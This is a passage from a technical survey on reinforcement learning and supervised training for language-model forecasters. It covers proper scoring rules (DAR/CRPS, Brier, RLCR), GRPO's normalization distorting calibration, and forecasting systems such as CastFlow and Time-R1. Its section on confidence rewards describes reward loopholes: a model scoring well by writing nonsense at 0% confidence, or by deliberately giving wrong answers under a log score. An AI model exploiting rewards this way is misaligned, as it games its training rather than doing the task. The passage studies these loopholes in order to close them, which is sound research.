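A pointwise reward based on squared error pushes all the rollouts towards the average outcome, so sampling the model repeatedly gives very little information about how far tomorrow's price might differ from the forecast.

In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, reinforcement learning made a model's answers much more consistent but barely more accurate. The 4-billion-parameter model was trained to predict the running time of code for graphics processors. After supervised fine-tuning, its repeated answers for the same program had a typical standard deviation of 0.014 milliseconds, close to its average error of 0.013. After reinforcement learning with a squared-error reward, the average error was 0.012, about twelve times the standard deviation, which had fallen to 0.001.

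The spread is healthier after SFT because the SFT loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities match the forecaster's real beliefs. If a price is equally likely to be 40 or 60, the expected loss is lowest when the model writes each number half the time. But SFT ignores numerical distance, so several researchers have looked for rewards that account for distance and still favor an honest spread.

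### Scoring a group of answers together

Distribution-Aware Reward (DAR) treats all the rollouts for a prompt as a single forecast. For $K$ rollouts with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and a true value $y$, the group's score is

$$R = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|p_k-y| + \frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K}|p_k-p_l|$$

The group's reward is half the average distance between its answers, minus their average distance from the correct value. This is the negative of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule for numerical predictions.

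When a price is equally likely to be 40 or 60, a model that always answers 50 misses by 10 and has no spread, so it scores −10. A model that answers 40 half the time and 60 half the time also misses by 10 on average, but its answers differ from each other by 10 on average, so it receives a credit of 5 and scores −5. The score therefore rewards spread that reflects real uncertainty, and a user who needs the average can still get 50 by averaging the samples. When there is no uncertainty, the credit for spread is always smaller than the penalty for the misses that spread causes, so the best strategy is to give the true value every time.

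GRPO needs a separate reward for each rollout, so DAR computes the group's score with and without that rollout and uses the difference as its reward. Suppose the true value is 5 and three rollouts predict 3, 4 and 8. Their average error is 2 and the credit for spread is 1.11, so the group's score is 1.11 − 2 = −0.89.

| Prediction | Group's score without it | DAR reward | GRPO advantage with DAR | GRPO advantage with squared error |
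|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.00 | 0.11 | −1.41 | +0.20 |
| 4 | −1.25 | 0.36 | +0.71 | +1.11 |
| 8 | −1.25 | 0.36 | +0.71 | −1.31 |

The 8 is three times as far from the target as the 4, yet it earns the same reward because it is the only answer above the target. The 3 earns the least because the 4 is also below the target and closer to it. Squared error would instead encourage the 3 and strongly discourage the 8.

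The formula is guaranteed to reward honesty only when it is computed over the full distribution of answers. With $K$ rollouts, the credit it gives for spread is on average $(K-1)/K$ of the proper amount, which is 8% too little with 12 rollouts and 25% too little with four. Small groups therefore push the model towards answers that are slightly too close together.

### What DAR changed

The experiments compared DAR with SFT and with squared-error reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B. DAR and squared-error reinforcement learning both used 12 rollouts per prompt. At test time, the prediction was the average of 32 samples.

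| Task and measure | SFT | Squared-error RL | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time of graphics code, rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Memory use of Python code, rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Solubility of molecules, root mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.871 |
| Hydration energy of molecules, root mean squared error | 2.755 | 2.561 | 2.360 |
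| Lipophilicity of molecules, root mean squared error | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.776 |

Squared-error reinforcement learning gave nearly the same results as SFT except on hydration energy. As with GenRe², averaging many samples leaves pointwise training less to improve. Of the ways to train the language model, DAR did best on all five tasks, and its lead was statistically significant on all but solubility. But Uni-Mol, a specialized model that uses molecules' three-dimensional shape, had lower errors than the DAR-trained model on all three molecule tasks (0.788, 1.480 and 0.603).

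One likely reason that rewarding spread improves the average is that errors on opposite sides of the true value cancel. On the running-time task, 53.6% of programs had rollouts on both sides of the true value with DAR, compared with 37.7% with squared error. Spread alone doesn't help. Adding a variance bonus to the squared-error reward left the rank correlation at 0.59, and an entropy bonus lowered it to 0.52. DAR also needs enough rollouts. With four, it reached only 0.59, no better than squared error, while eight were enough for 0.65.

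The evidence on calibration is more mixed. Across the five tasks, the share of true values inside the models' 90% ranges differed from 90% by an average of 42 percentage points after squared-error training, 15 after SFT and 3 after DAR. But those figures come after a correction that rescaled each model's spread. On running times, the uncorrected DAR samples had a standard deviation of 0.005 milliseconds, while the average error was 0.011 milliseconds. SFT also had a better CRPS on this task (0.307 against 0.339, where lower is better), even though DAR optimizes CRPS. A few difficult programs, where users most need a wide range, caused the gap. Without the worst 2% of cases, DAR scored slightly better than SFT.

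### Probabilities that a program can check

A model can also state its uncertainty, for example as a 70% chance that tomorrow's noon price exceeds 50. A program can compare the stated probability with what happened, even though no one can look up the true probability. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. If the real chance is 70%, the expected Brier score is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%. A model therefore minimizes the score it expects by stating the probability it believes.

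A right-or-wrong reward does not have this property. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that maximizing the average reward can put most of a model's probability on a single output. *SanSi* (2026) describes a small fix for a model that chooses among fixed options, which is to subtract the probability the model gave its chosen option from the reward. Suppose one option is right 70% of the time and the other 30%. Once the model chooses them with those same probabilities, either choice earns zero on average, so training no longer pushes it in either direction. On average, this reward produces the same update as training on the Brier score.

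The Brier score treats outcomes as unrelated categories, which is a drawback when they have an order. In *GPU Forecasters* (2026), a model predicts how much a change will speed up a program by giving a probability to each of eight ordered bins. Suppose the true speedup falls in bin 4. A forecast split evenly between bins 4 and 5 gets the same Brier score as one split evenly between bins 4 and 8. CRPS, measured in bins, gives them 0.25 and 1, penalizing the first less because bin 5 is closer to bin 4. Because each rollout contains a whole distribution, a program can score it on its own, whereas DAR must compare rollouts with one another.

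### How dividing by the standard deviation distorts the reward

A proper scoring rule can still produce dishonest forecasts if the training algorithm alters the rewards afterwards. GRPO does this when it divides by the group's standard deviation. A group of two rollouts gets advantages of +1 and −1 whether its rewards are −1 and −2 or −100 and −200, so the size of the difference doesn't affect how strongly the update favors the better rollout.

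For probabilities, the size of that difference gives a forecaster the incentive to state the probability it believes. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, one rollout states 80% and another states 90%, and the reward is the negative Brier score.

- If the event happens, the rewards are −0.04 and −0.01, so the 90% forecast leads by 0.03.
- If it does not happen, the rewards are −0.64 and −0.81, so the 80% forecast leads by 0.17.

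Weighted by probability, the 90% forecast's lead is worth 0.024 and the honest forecast's lead is worth 0.034, so the honest forecast scores better on average. After the division, every lead counts the same, whatever its size. The 90% forecast then gets +1 four times out of five and −1 otherwise, an average of +0.6. A 99% forecast would beat a 90% forecast in the same way.

For larger groups, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derived the probabilities that the divided rewards actually favor:

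$$\tilde q_k \propto \frac{q_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}$$

Here $q_k$ is the real chance of outcome $k$, $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the rollouts' rewards when that outcome occurs, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. If the forecasts cluster around 80%, their Brier rewards vary about four times as much when the event doesn't happen, so those cases lose three quarters of their weight. The forecast that training favors then rises from 80% to about 94%, and once the forecasts cluster there, to about 98%. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

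In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested this on random outcomes. They first trained a toy model to estimate the rate of "yes" answers in each of 20 categories. The reward was the log-probability of the observed answer. With standard GRPO, the model learned to state 1% for every category with a true rate below one half and 99% for every category above it. Without the division, its probabilities nearly matched the true rates.

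They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the event occurred.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, toy model | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
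| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 106 billion parameters, which searches news articles and gives a probability to each possible outcome of an event. Their version of the Brier score sums the squared gaps over all outcomes and runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The model scored 0.731 before training, 0.763 after training with the division, and 0.673 after training without it. Some of the difference between the two trained versions comes from unreadable answers. Out of 3,188 answers, 121 were unreadable with the division and three without. But the model trained without the division also did significantly better on the forecasts that both versions answered properly, while accuracy did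 not differ significantly.

The best version of that model reached 0.626. Ye and colleagues also gave the original and trained models the same articles. The trained model's score was better by about 0.06, whereas better articles improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, the step that the division distorts.

The division is useful because it let the DAR experiments keep the same settings for milliseconds, bytes and chemical units. Without it, a squared-error reward in bytes would overwhelm one in milliseconds, so the developer has to choose a scale. However, the division was the main reason GRPO did badly with GenRe² in base 10, and it may also have hurt DAR. Rewards within a group tend to vary more when the true value lies outside the range of the predictions, so dividing reduces the influence of surprising outcomes.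 This could be one reason DAR's predictions of running time were too close together.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence

When a model chooses its own answer as well as its confidence, the Brier score alone has a loophole. A model that writes nonsense and states 0% confidence gets a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed it by adding a reward for being right. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

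$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They proved that the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its real chance of being right. The algebra is short. If that chance is $p$, an honest model loses $p(1-p)$ on average to the Brier term and gains $p$ from correctness, leaving $p^2$, which always rises with $p$.

Some proper scoring rules don't work here. The table shows the expected reward for an honest model under four combinations. One of them uses the log score, which is the log of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome.

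| Chance that the answer is right | Brier alone | Correctness + log score | Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | Double correctness + Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.0525 |
| 30% | −0.21 | −0.31 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 60% | −0.24 | −0.07 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

With the log score, a model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer than by giving one with a 60% chance of being right. No fixed bonus for correctness can rule this out entirely, because the log score's penalties have no limit.

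Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. Ordinary RLVR gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while RLCR gave 62.1% and 0.03. On mathematics problems, where the training answers were all numbers, accuracy was about 73% with both methods, and RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. They trained without dividing by the standard deviation.

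The reward improved calibration more than the instructions did. Prompting the ordinary RLVR model to analyze its own uncertainty reduced its calibration error on the factual questions only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis. A separate model trained to judge the RLVR model's answers reached 0.07, nearly as good as RLCR with the analysis, but this approach requires the developer to train and run two models.

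The improvement was weaker on unfamiliar material. Averaged over six other datasets, the model trained on factual questions had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the original model and 0.46 after ordinary RLVR. An error of 21 percentage points is still large for anyone relying on the stated confidence.

### OpenForecaster's three rewards

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, applied this idea to news events. They trained OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 52,000 questions that another model generated from news articles. One example is who will become prime minister of Ukraine by a given date. The answers are mostly names of people and places. Chandak and colleagues removed questions with numerical answers, so the only number the model gives is its confidence. A small language model judges whether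 the answer matches the recorded one, and a formula then scores the confidence.

They compared three rewards on 207 validation questions. Their "Brier score" is the same as the RLCR reward because it already includes a point for a correct answer. Their combined reward adds another point, so it matches the last column of the table above.

Rewarding accuracy alone ruined calibration. The model's average Brier score, on a scale where higher is better, fell below zero, the score a model would get by always stating 0% confidence. The Brier reward fixed calibration but raised accuracy less, and the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. Compared with the Brier reward alone, the combined reward cut that share to about 4% and gave higher accuracy with an equally good Brier score.

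The table shows what is probably the reason. On a hard question, a guess with a 5% chance of being right gets an average Brier reward of 0.0025, hardly more than the zero for "Unknown". The extra point raises this to 0.0525, 21 times as much, and doesn't affect calibration because it doesn't depend on the stated confidence. Chandak and colleagues also left out the division by the standard deviation, which would have enlarged both small differences in reward and the noise. They separately tried SFT before reinforcement learning and tested calibration on other benchmarks.

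Reinforcement learning can still leave a forecaster overconfident. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found that another 8-billion-parameter forecaster, trained with an RLVR-style method, was overconfident at every level of sampling randomness they tried. A small classifier that read the model's internal activations gave much better calibrated probabilities than the ones the model wrote, so the activations contained information about the model's likely errors that its stated confidence did not reflect.

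### Matching the reward to the task

Squared error remains a reasonable reward when the user needs one number, large errors are especially harmful, and there is time for only one sample. If the user can average many samples, the code and molecule results give little reason to add pointwise reinforcement learning after SFT.

DAR works well when the user needs a range for a quantity and the answers are short. In a test on solubility, a model trained with DAR used seven tokens when it wrote only the number and about 2,600 when it reasoned first, and reasoning made its predictions worse. Drawing 32 samples takes about 220 tokens without reasoning and more than 80,000 with it. A model that does need to reason can use fewer tokens by giving probabilities over ordered bins in a single answer, which is then scored with CRPS.

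For yes-or-no events, the Brier score is enough, because the probability is the whole answer and the model cannot avoid giving one by answering "Unknown". Chandak and colleagues used it alone for their yes-or-no questions. The log score is also proper for these events, but one confident mistake can produce an unlimited penalty. Ye and colleagues had to cap the penalty, which weakens the guarantee of honesty. Their model did about as well with either score.

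When the possible outcomes are known in advance, the model should give a probability to each. Ye and colleagues trained their large model with OpenForecaster's reward, which uses the model's confidence in only one answer, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other outcomes. The model's Brier score was 0.765, worse than before training, although this version also learned from fixed sets of articles and searched less at test time. A reward for correctness plus confidence makes more sense when nobody can list the possible answers, and it should give correctness more weight as the questions get harder.

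## Supervised training first, then reinforcement learning

A reward can only compare answers that the model writes, so even a well-designed reward provides little training signal if most of those answers are unreadable. Developers of numerical forecasters therefore usually begin with SFT and turn to RLVR once the model can produce a usable answer.

### Why start with examples

Suppose a model writes a readable list of 24 prices in only 2% of its rollouts. In groups of eight rollouts, about 85% of groups will contain no readable forecast and 14% will contain exactly one. The model can learn the right format from a single readable forecast, but it needs at least two in the same group to learn which forecasts are more accurate, and only about 1% of groups have them. If SFT raises the readable share to 95%, practically every group contains several forecasts to compare.

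SFT examples also show the model how to reason from the evidence to a number, but they teach it to imitate the teacher's forecasts. RLVR can reward a forecast that is better than the teacher's.

How much SFT a model needs depends on what it can already do. Many models that developers fine-tune can follow general instructions, and some produce the required format on request. For those, SFT may add little.

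### How CastFlow divides the work

In CastFlow, the electricity system from the earlier sections, Grok 4 does the planning and checking, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B writes the forecast. Pan and colleagues describe four steps for each new case:

1. Grok 4 looks at the recent data and at similar cases from a library, then chooses which diagnostic tools to run. To build the library, the developers tried several plans on each training case and kept the one that led to the lowest error.
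2. The tools run. One always produces the draft forecast, by finding the group of past windows most like the current one and averaging the forecasts of conventional models that have a track record on that group. A model whose past loss was lower by 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight. Other tools measure trends, volatility and links with related series.
3. Qwen3-4B reads the data, the draft and the tools' results, and writes its reasoning and a complete forecast.
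4. A program checks the format, and Grok 4 judges whether the forecast fits the tools' results. If either check fails, the system tries again with feedback. When it runs out of attempts, it uses an earlier readable forecast or, failing that, the draft.

Only Qwen3-4B learns. Grok 4 stays frozen, meaning that its parameters never change, so the training cannot damage its general abilities.

The SFT stage trains Qwen3-4B for one epoch on examples written by Grok 4, the teacher model. Three rounds of GRPO follow, with eight rollouts per case, no KL penalty and a learning rate 25 times lower than in SFT. The reward combines accuracy with improvement over the draft.

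All eight rollouts start from the same draft and the same tool results, so any difference in reward comes from what Qwen3-4B wrote. This stage omits the fourth step, so a forecast can earn a high reward even if Grok 4 would have rejected it.

### CastFlow's results

Pan and colleagues trained one model on ten datasets together and compared the full system with 21 others, including classical statistical methods, specialized neural networks and other systems built on language models. The table gives the MSE of CastFlow and of the best competing system on each dataset.

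| Dataset | Strongest rival | Rival's MSE | CastFlow's MSE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian electricity price | iTransformer | 606.71 | 546.87 | −9.9% |
| German electricity price | PatchTST | 208.93 | 200.47 | −4.0% |
| French electricity price | PatchTST | 797.42 | 707.96 | −11.2% |
| Nordic electricity price | AlphaCast | 24.16 | 23.92 | −1.0% |
| PJM electricity price (US) | Chronos | 25.70 | 27.45 | +6.8% |
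| Transformer oil temperature, hourly | Time-R1 | 8.02 | 8.00 | −0.2% |
| Transformer oil temperature, every 15 minutes | AlphaCast | 2.48 | 2.36 | −4.8% |
| Wind power | DLinear | 1932.59 | 1719.99 | −11.0% |
| Solar power | Time-LLM | 17.25 | 16.90 | −2.0% |
| River flow | TimeXer | 4.83 | 3.60 | −25.5% |

CastFlow also had the lowest MAE on every dataset except PJM. On PJM, four other methods had a lower MSE and three had a lower MAE. Pan and colleagues do not explain why.

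Two-stage training does not account for all of CastFlow's lead. CastFlow can use forecasts of demand or generation for the hours it has to predict, while some rivals accept only the history of the target series. On river flow, where its lead is largest, removing the library of past cases raised CastFlow's error from 3.60 to 4.63, close to the strongest rival's.

The checks in the fourth step had an even larger effect. Without them, the error on the Belgian market rose from 547 to 1,028, and on wind power from 1,720 to 5,102. The trained model must therefore still produce some very poor answers, which the full system usually catches. Pan and colleagues note that this test doesn't separate the effect of Grok 4's judgment from that of the simpler format checks and fallbacks.

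To measure what each training stage contributed, they removed SFT and RLVR one at a time. On all eight datasets in their chart, using both stages gave a lower error than using either alone. This supports using both, but the chart gives only one error measure per dataset and no error ranges, which isn't enough to establish how much each stage contributes.

They also had Grok 4 write the forecasts itself. It beat the untrained Qwen3-4B on every dataset shown except the German market, but the trained Qwen3-4B beat both on all of them. In this system, training on the task mattered more than model size. The result is weaker evidence of how a small model would compare with a large one given the same training.

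### Time-R1 learns from hindsight

Two related systems use the same order of stages. Both share authors with CastFlow, so they are not fully independent evidence for the recipe.

In *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Time-R1 from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Time-R1 has no draft forecast or tools, so it must predict from past values and a description of the data.

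Time-R1's 3,000 SFT examples come from DeepSeek-R1, which first wrote several forecasts for each case. The developers kept the most accurate forecast, then showed DeepSeek-R1 the true values and asked it to revise its reasoning to arrive at those values. Each final example pairs the revised reasoning with the true values. Unlike CastFlow's model, which imitates a good forecast, Time-R1 imitates an explanation written with hindsight. This could teach a model to find reasons for movements that nothing in the history predicted.

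In the reinforcement learning stage, the main reward is

$$r = 2\left(1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\,\mathrm{MSE}}}\right)$$

The MSE here is computed on rescaled values. The reward is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0.54 for an MSE of 0.5 and 0.24 for an MSE of 1. Other rewards cover the format, the length, the trend, the seasonal pattern, and whether the forecast has its peaks and troughs in the right places.

Zhou and colleagues also changed GRPO. They argue that a flat line or a copy of the recent past can earn a moderately good reward, so a group of mediocre forecasts may reinforce a dull habit. Their version, GRIP, samples 48 candidate rollouts per case and selects 16 for the update. It then weights each rollout by

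$$w_i = \frac{\max(r_i-\bar r,\,0)+\lambda}{\sum_j \left(\max(r_j-\bar r,\,0)+\lambda\right)}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\lambda$ is a small constant. A rollout with a below-average reward keeps only the tiny weight from $\lambda$. The update therefore concentrates on making good forecasts more likely and does little to make bad ones less likely. In training, GRIP converged faster than GRPO but ended with only a slightly higher reward.

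The training stages made a much larger difference. The table gives the MSE on three of the nine test datasets.

| Version | Transformer 1, hourly | Transformer 2, every 15 minutes | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 5.88 | 5.67 | 1,354 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 6.36 | 6.37 | 1,633 |
| SFT only | 13.22 | 12.59 | 3,424 |
| Both stages, without written reasoning | 6.06 | 5.91 | 1,447 |
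| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 6.71 | 7.01 | 4,047 |

Skipping SFT raised the error by 8% to 21%, while skipping reinforcement learning more than doubled it. On both transformers, the SFT-only model did much worse than DeepSeek-R1, which wrote its training examples. But it was trained on only 3,000 examples, once each. This short SFT stage was no substitute for reinforcement learning, though a longer or better one might have closed some of the gap.

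The written reasoning added only 3% to 7%. When Zhou and colleagues gave the model reasoning from a different case, its error rose by 11% to 17%, so the reasoning does influence the forecast. Still, teaching the model to reason seems to account for a fairly small part of the two stages' gains.

### Cast-R1 also learns to choose its tools

In *Learning Agentic Time Series Forecasting via Trajectory Distillation and Memory-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the small model does the planning as well. This single model, Cast-R1, has 8 billion parameters. It chooses diagnostic tools, picks one of four conventional forecasting models, and then revises that model's forecast.

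For SFT, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked through complete episodes on ten datasets. Tao and colleagues discarded episodes in which tools failed or the forecast was unusable, then kept the 120 with the lowest error on each dataset, 1,200 in total. Ranking episodes across a whole dataset probably favors quiet periods, which are easy to forecast. CastFlow avoids this bias by comparing several answers to the same case. Cast-R1 may compensate for the bias during reinforcement learning, which moves from simple patterns to more complex ones.

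The second stage used GRPO with eight complete episodes per case and a KL penalty. The reward depends only on the final forecast, but its advantage applies to everything the model wrote along the way, including its choice of tools. The accuracy score is

$$q = \frac{1}{1+\log(1+\mathrm{MSE})}$$

This score falls slowly, from 0.59 at an MSE of 1 to 0.18 at an MSE of 100, so it can still distinguish a bad forecast from a much worse one, whereas Time-R1's score is already close to zero at an MSE of 3. As in Time-R1, the full reward also covers trend, seasonality, peaks and troughs.

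Cast-R1 had the lowest MSE on nine of the ten datasets and the lowest MAE on seven. PJM was again the exception on MSE (26.91, against 26.54 for AlphaCast). Tao and colleagues chart the training stages for four datasets. On these, removing reinforcement learning raised the error most, and removing SFT also raised it. Removing the conventional forecasting models raised the error on the German market from 184 to 564.

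The published errors don't reliably rank the three systems. PatchTST, a conventional network used as a baseline in both studies, has an MSE of 627 on the Belgian market in CastFlow's results and 513 in Cast-R1's. This difference between test set-ups is larger than the one between CastFlow and Cast-R1 themselves.

### OpenForecaster does without SFT

Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster, which predicts news events and states its confidence, using reinforcement learning without a separate SFT stage first. They point out that detailed, correct reasoning about future events is hard to obtain, so good SFT examples are scarce. Their starting model, Qwen3-8B, could already reason at length. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no previous reinforcement learning, and its accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points. A separate SFT stage may have been less necessary because short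 answers to news questions are easier to format than a list of 96 numbers.

### Mixing both signals in one stage

Some researchers have tried to combine SFT and reinforcement learning in a single stage. If all eight rollouts fail on a hard mathematics problem, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Mixed-policy methods fill this gap with solutions from a stronger model. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, compared five of them:

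- LUFFY adds a stronger model's solution to the group of rollouts. If all the model's own rollouts fail, that solution gets a large advantage, so the model can learn from a problem that it cannot yet solve.
- ReLIFT alternates between the two methods, using SFT on problems that the model failed during reinforcement learning.
- SRFT adds the two losses together in every batch and adjusts their weights according to the model's entropy.
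- Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of a stronger model's solution and lets it write the rest.
- HPT applies SFT to a problem when every rollout fails, and GRPO otherwise.

The papers that introduced these methods reported better results than SFT followed by reinforcement learning, but Limozin and colleagues found that many of the comparisons used a faulty version of SFT.

The main fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software often splits a batch into smaller parts, computes a gradient (the adjustment to the model) for each part, and adds the gradients up. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed used only the gradient from the first part and silently dropped the others. The model still learned, but less well, so the fault was not obvious. The bug dated from September 2024 and affected the SFT baselines but not the mixed-policy methods, which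 ran on different software.

A second bug gave tokens the wrong weights. The software averaged the loss within each part of a batch and then averaged those averages. If one part has 100 tokens and another has 900, each token in the short part counts nine times as much as one in the long part.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the two bugs separately and together. SFT with both bugs averaged 48.3 on six tests, mostly of mathematics. Fixing only the token weights raised the average to 49.1, fixing only the gradients raised it to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. An SFT run in separate software averaged 53.8, which suggests that the fixes were complete.

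Another problem with SRFT's baseline was that it used a learning rate ten times lower than the others' and a batch twice as large. Limozin and colleagues reproduced it and got 48.3, compared with 53.8 under the more usual settings. The higher score cut SRFT's lead over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1.

They then ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT), followed by 500 steps of GRPO, on about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The table shows average scores. The three tests outside mathematics cover science and general knowledge.

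| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |

The two-stage recipe did best in mathematics on both models. Its advantage was much larger on Llama, which had less mathematics in its original training data. After SFT, Llama began reinforcement learning with about 60% of its answers correct. Under LUFFY and ReLIFT, it started near zero and never passed 30%. This fits the argument for starting with examples, since SFT helped most where the model could rarely get a reward without it.

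The sequence can also require less computation. With a higher learning rate and only 50 steps of GRPO, the Qwen model still scored 55.6 in mathematics. The whole run used about 55% as much computation as LUFFY and 41% as much as ReLIFT.

SRFT kept its lead on the other subjects, so the single-stage approach may still have advantages. Limozin and colleagues also took several of the rival methods' scores from the original papers, which had used a different prompt format for Llama. No one tested a mixed method on a model that had already been through sound SFT, and that combination might beat both approaches.

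All of this evidence comes from mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. The case for mixing is probably weaker in forecasting, where a graded reward can still rank eight poor forecasts. A stronger model's answer is also less useful there, because it is only another forecast and may be no better than the small model's own.

### Could SFT do as well with a better recipe?

The same findings could also be used to argue against reinforcement learning. If a software bug and a poor learning rate made SFT look weak in several studies, other comparisons may have underestimated it too. With the bugs fixed, SFT alone beat LUFFY, ReLIFT and Prefix-RFT in mathematics on the Qwen model, and all five mixed methods on Llama. Better settings raised scores by 5.5 points on one set of tests, while adding GRPO raised them by 4.8 on a similar set.

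GRPO still improved on the repaired SFT by 4.8 points on Qwen and 9.8 on Llama, with little variation across three runs. This is good evidence that, for mathematics, the second stage adds something that ordinary SFT on the same problems does not.

Forecasting has no equally careful test. In CastFlow, SFT showed the model one teacher answer per case, only once, whereas three rounds of GRPO gave it 24 scored attempts at each case. The SFT-only version therefore had far less training, as well as a different kind. Time-R1 and Cast-R1 have the same imbalance. The code and molecule results in the previous section also give some reason to doubt that reinforcement learning adds much, because with a squared-error reward it barely improved on SFT once the developer averaged 32 samples.

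A fair comparison would start both methods from the same model and use the same training cases, including the true values. It would also use the same amount of computation for each, including what the teacher needs to write examples, and put the same effort into choosing settings. The SFT process should also be allowed to use the checker. For example, the small model could write several forecasts for each case, and the developer could train it on the closest one and repeat the process. One of the *DeepSeekMath* runs similarly trained on newly generated correct answers.

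Both models should be tested with the same tools, the same draft forecast and the same number of samples and retries, and each result should come from several training runs. CastFlow beats its strongest rival by 5% or less on five of the nine datasets where it leads, and the choice of learning rate alone could plausibly make that much difference.

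## The view that reinforcement learning preserves general ability and supervised training erodes it

Forecasting errors measure only how training affected the target task. Many researchers think SFT and reinforcement learning differ more in how they affect the model's other abilities. On this view, SFT trains a model to imitate text that someone else wrote, which disturbs skills unrelated to the new task. Reinforcement learning leaves those skills largely intact because it mostly changes how often the model writes things it could already write.

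The evidence for this view comes mainly from mathematics and science questions, not forecasting, and other researchers have found that reinforcement learning narrows models too. The view has also become more precise since 2025. Its strongest version is now that models keep their general ability because they train on on-policy data, which is text they wrote themselves during training, and not because of the reward.

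### Where the slogan comes from

The view's slogan comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained models on GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, and V-IRL, a visual navigation task, then tested them with different rules or different images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did much better after these changes than those trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which tended to keep applying the rules from training.

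That result concerns transfer to new versions of the same task. It doesn't show whether the model can still write code or follow instructions after training. It also doesn't justify dropping SFT, because Chu and colleagues ran SFT before reinforcement learning and found that they needed it to stabilize the format of the model's answers.

### Training on mathematics and testing everything else

The broadest comparison is *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, in which Huan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 public models trained to reason. They sorted their tests into mathematics, "other reasoning" (science, programming, planning and medical exams) and "non-reasoning" (questions about a passage, following instructions, spotting made-up facts and common sense about time).

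To compare models that had improved at mathematics by different amounts, they defined a transferability index. For each group of tests $g$, they first took the average relative gain over the base model:

$$G_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b=1}^{n_g}\left(\frac{a_b}{a_b^{0}}-1\right)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of tests in the group, $a_b$ is the trained model's score on test $b$, and $a_b^{0}$ is the base model's score on it. The index divides this gain by the gain in mathematics:

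$$\mathrm{TI}_g = 100\times\frac{G_g}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

An index of 50 means that the model's relative gain outside mathematics was half its gain in mathematics. For a model that improved at mathematics, a negative index means that it got worse at the other tasks.

In the detailed comparison, all nine SFT models had a negative index on non-reasoning tasks, from −3 to −166. Five of the six models trained with reinforcement learning had a positive index, from 11 to 105, and the sixth had an index of −7. The contrast was weaker on other reasoning tasks, where eight of the nine SFT models also had a positive index.

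These public models differ in more than the training method. Seven of the nine SFT models started from a version that could already follow instructions and hold a conversation, so they had more conversational skill to lose than the six reinforcement learning models, which all started from a base model.

Huan and colleagues dealt with this by training their own models from one starting point, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they had a larger model write two sets of solutions, one with its long "thinking" mode on and one with it off, and filtered both by rejection sampling. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem, a reward for the right answer and no KL penalty.

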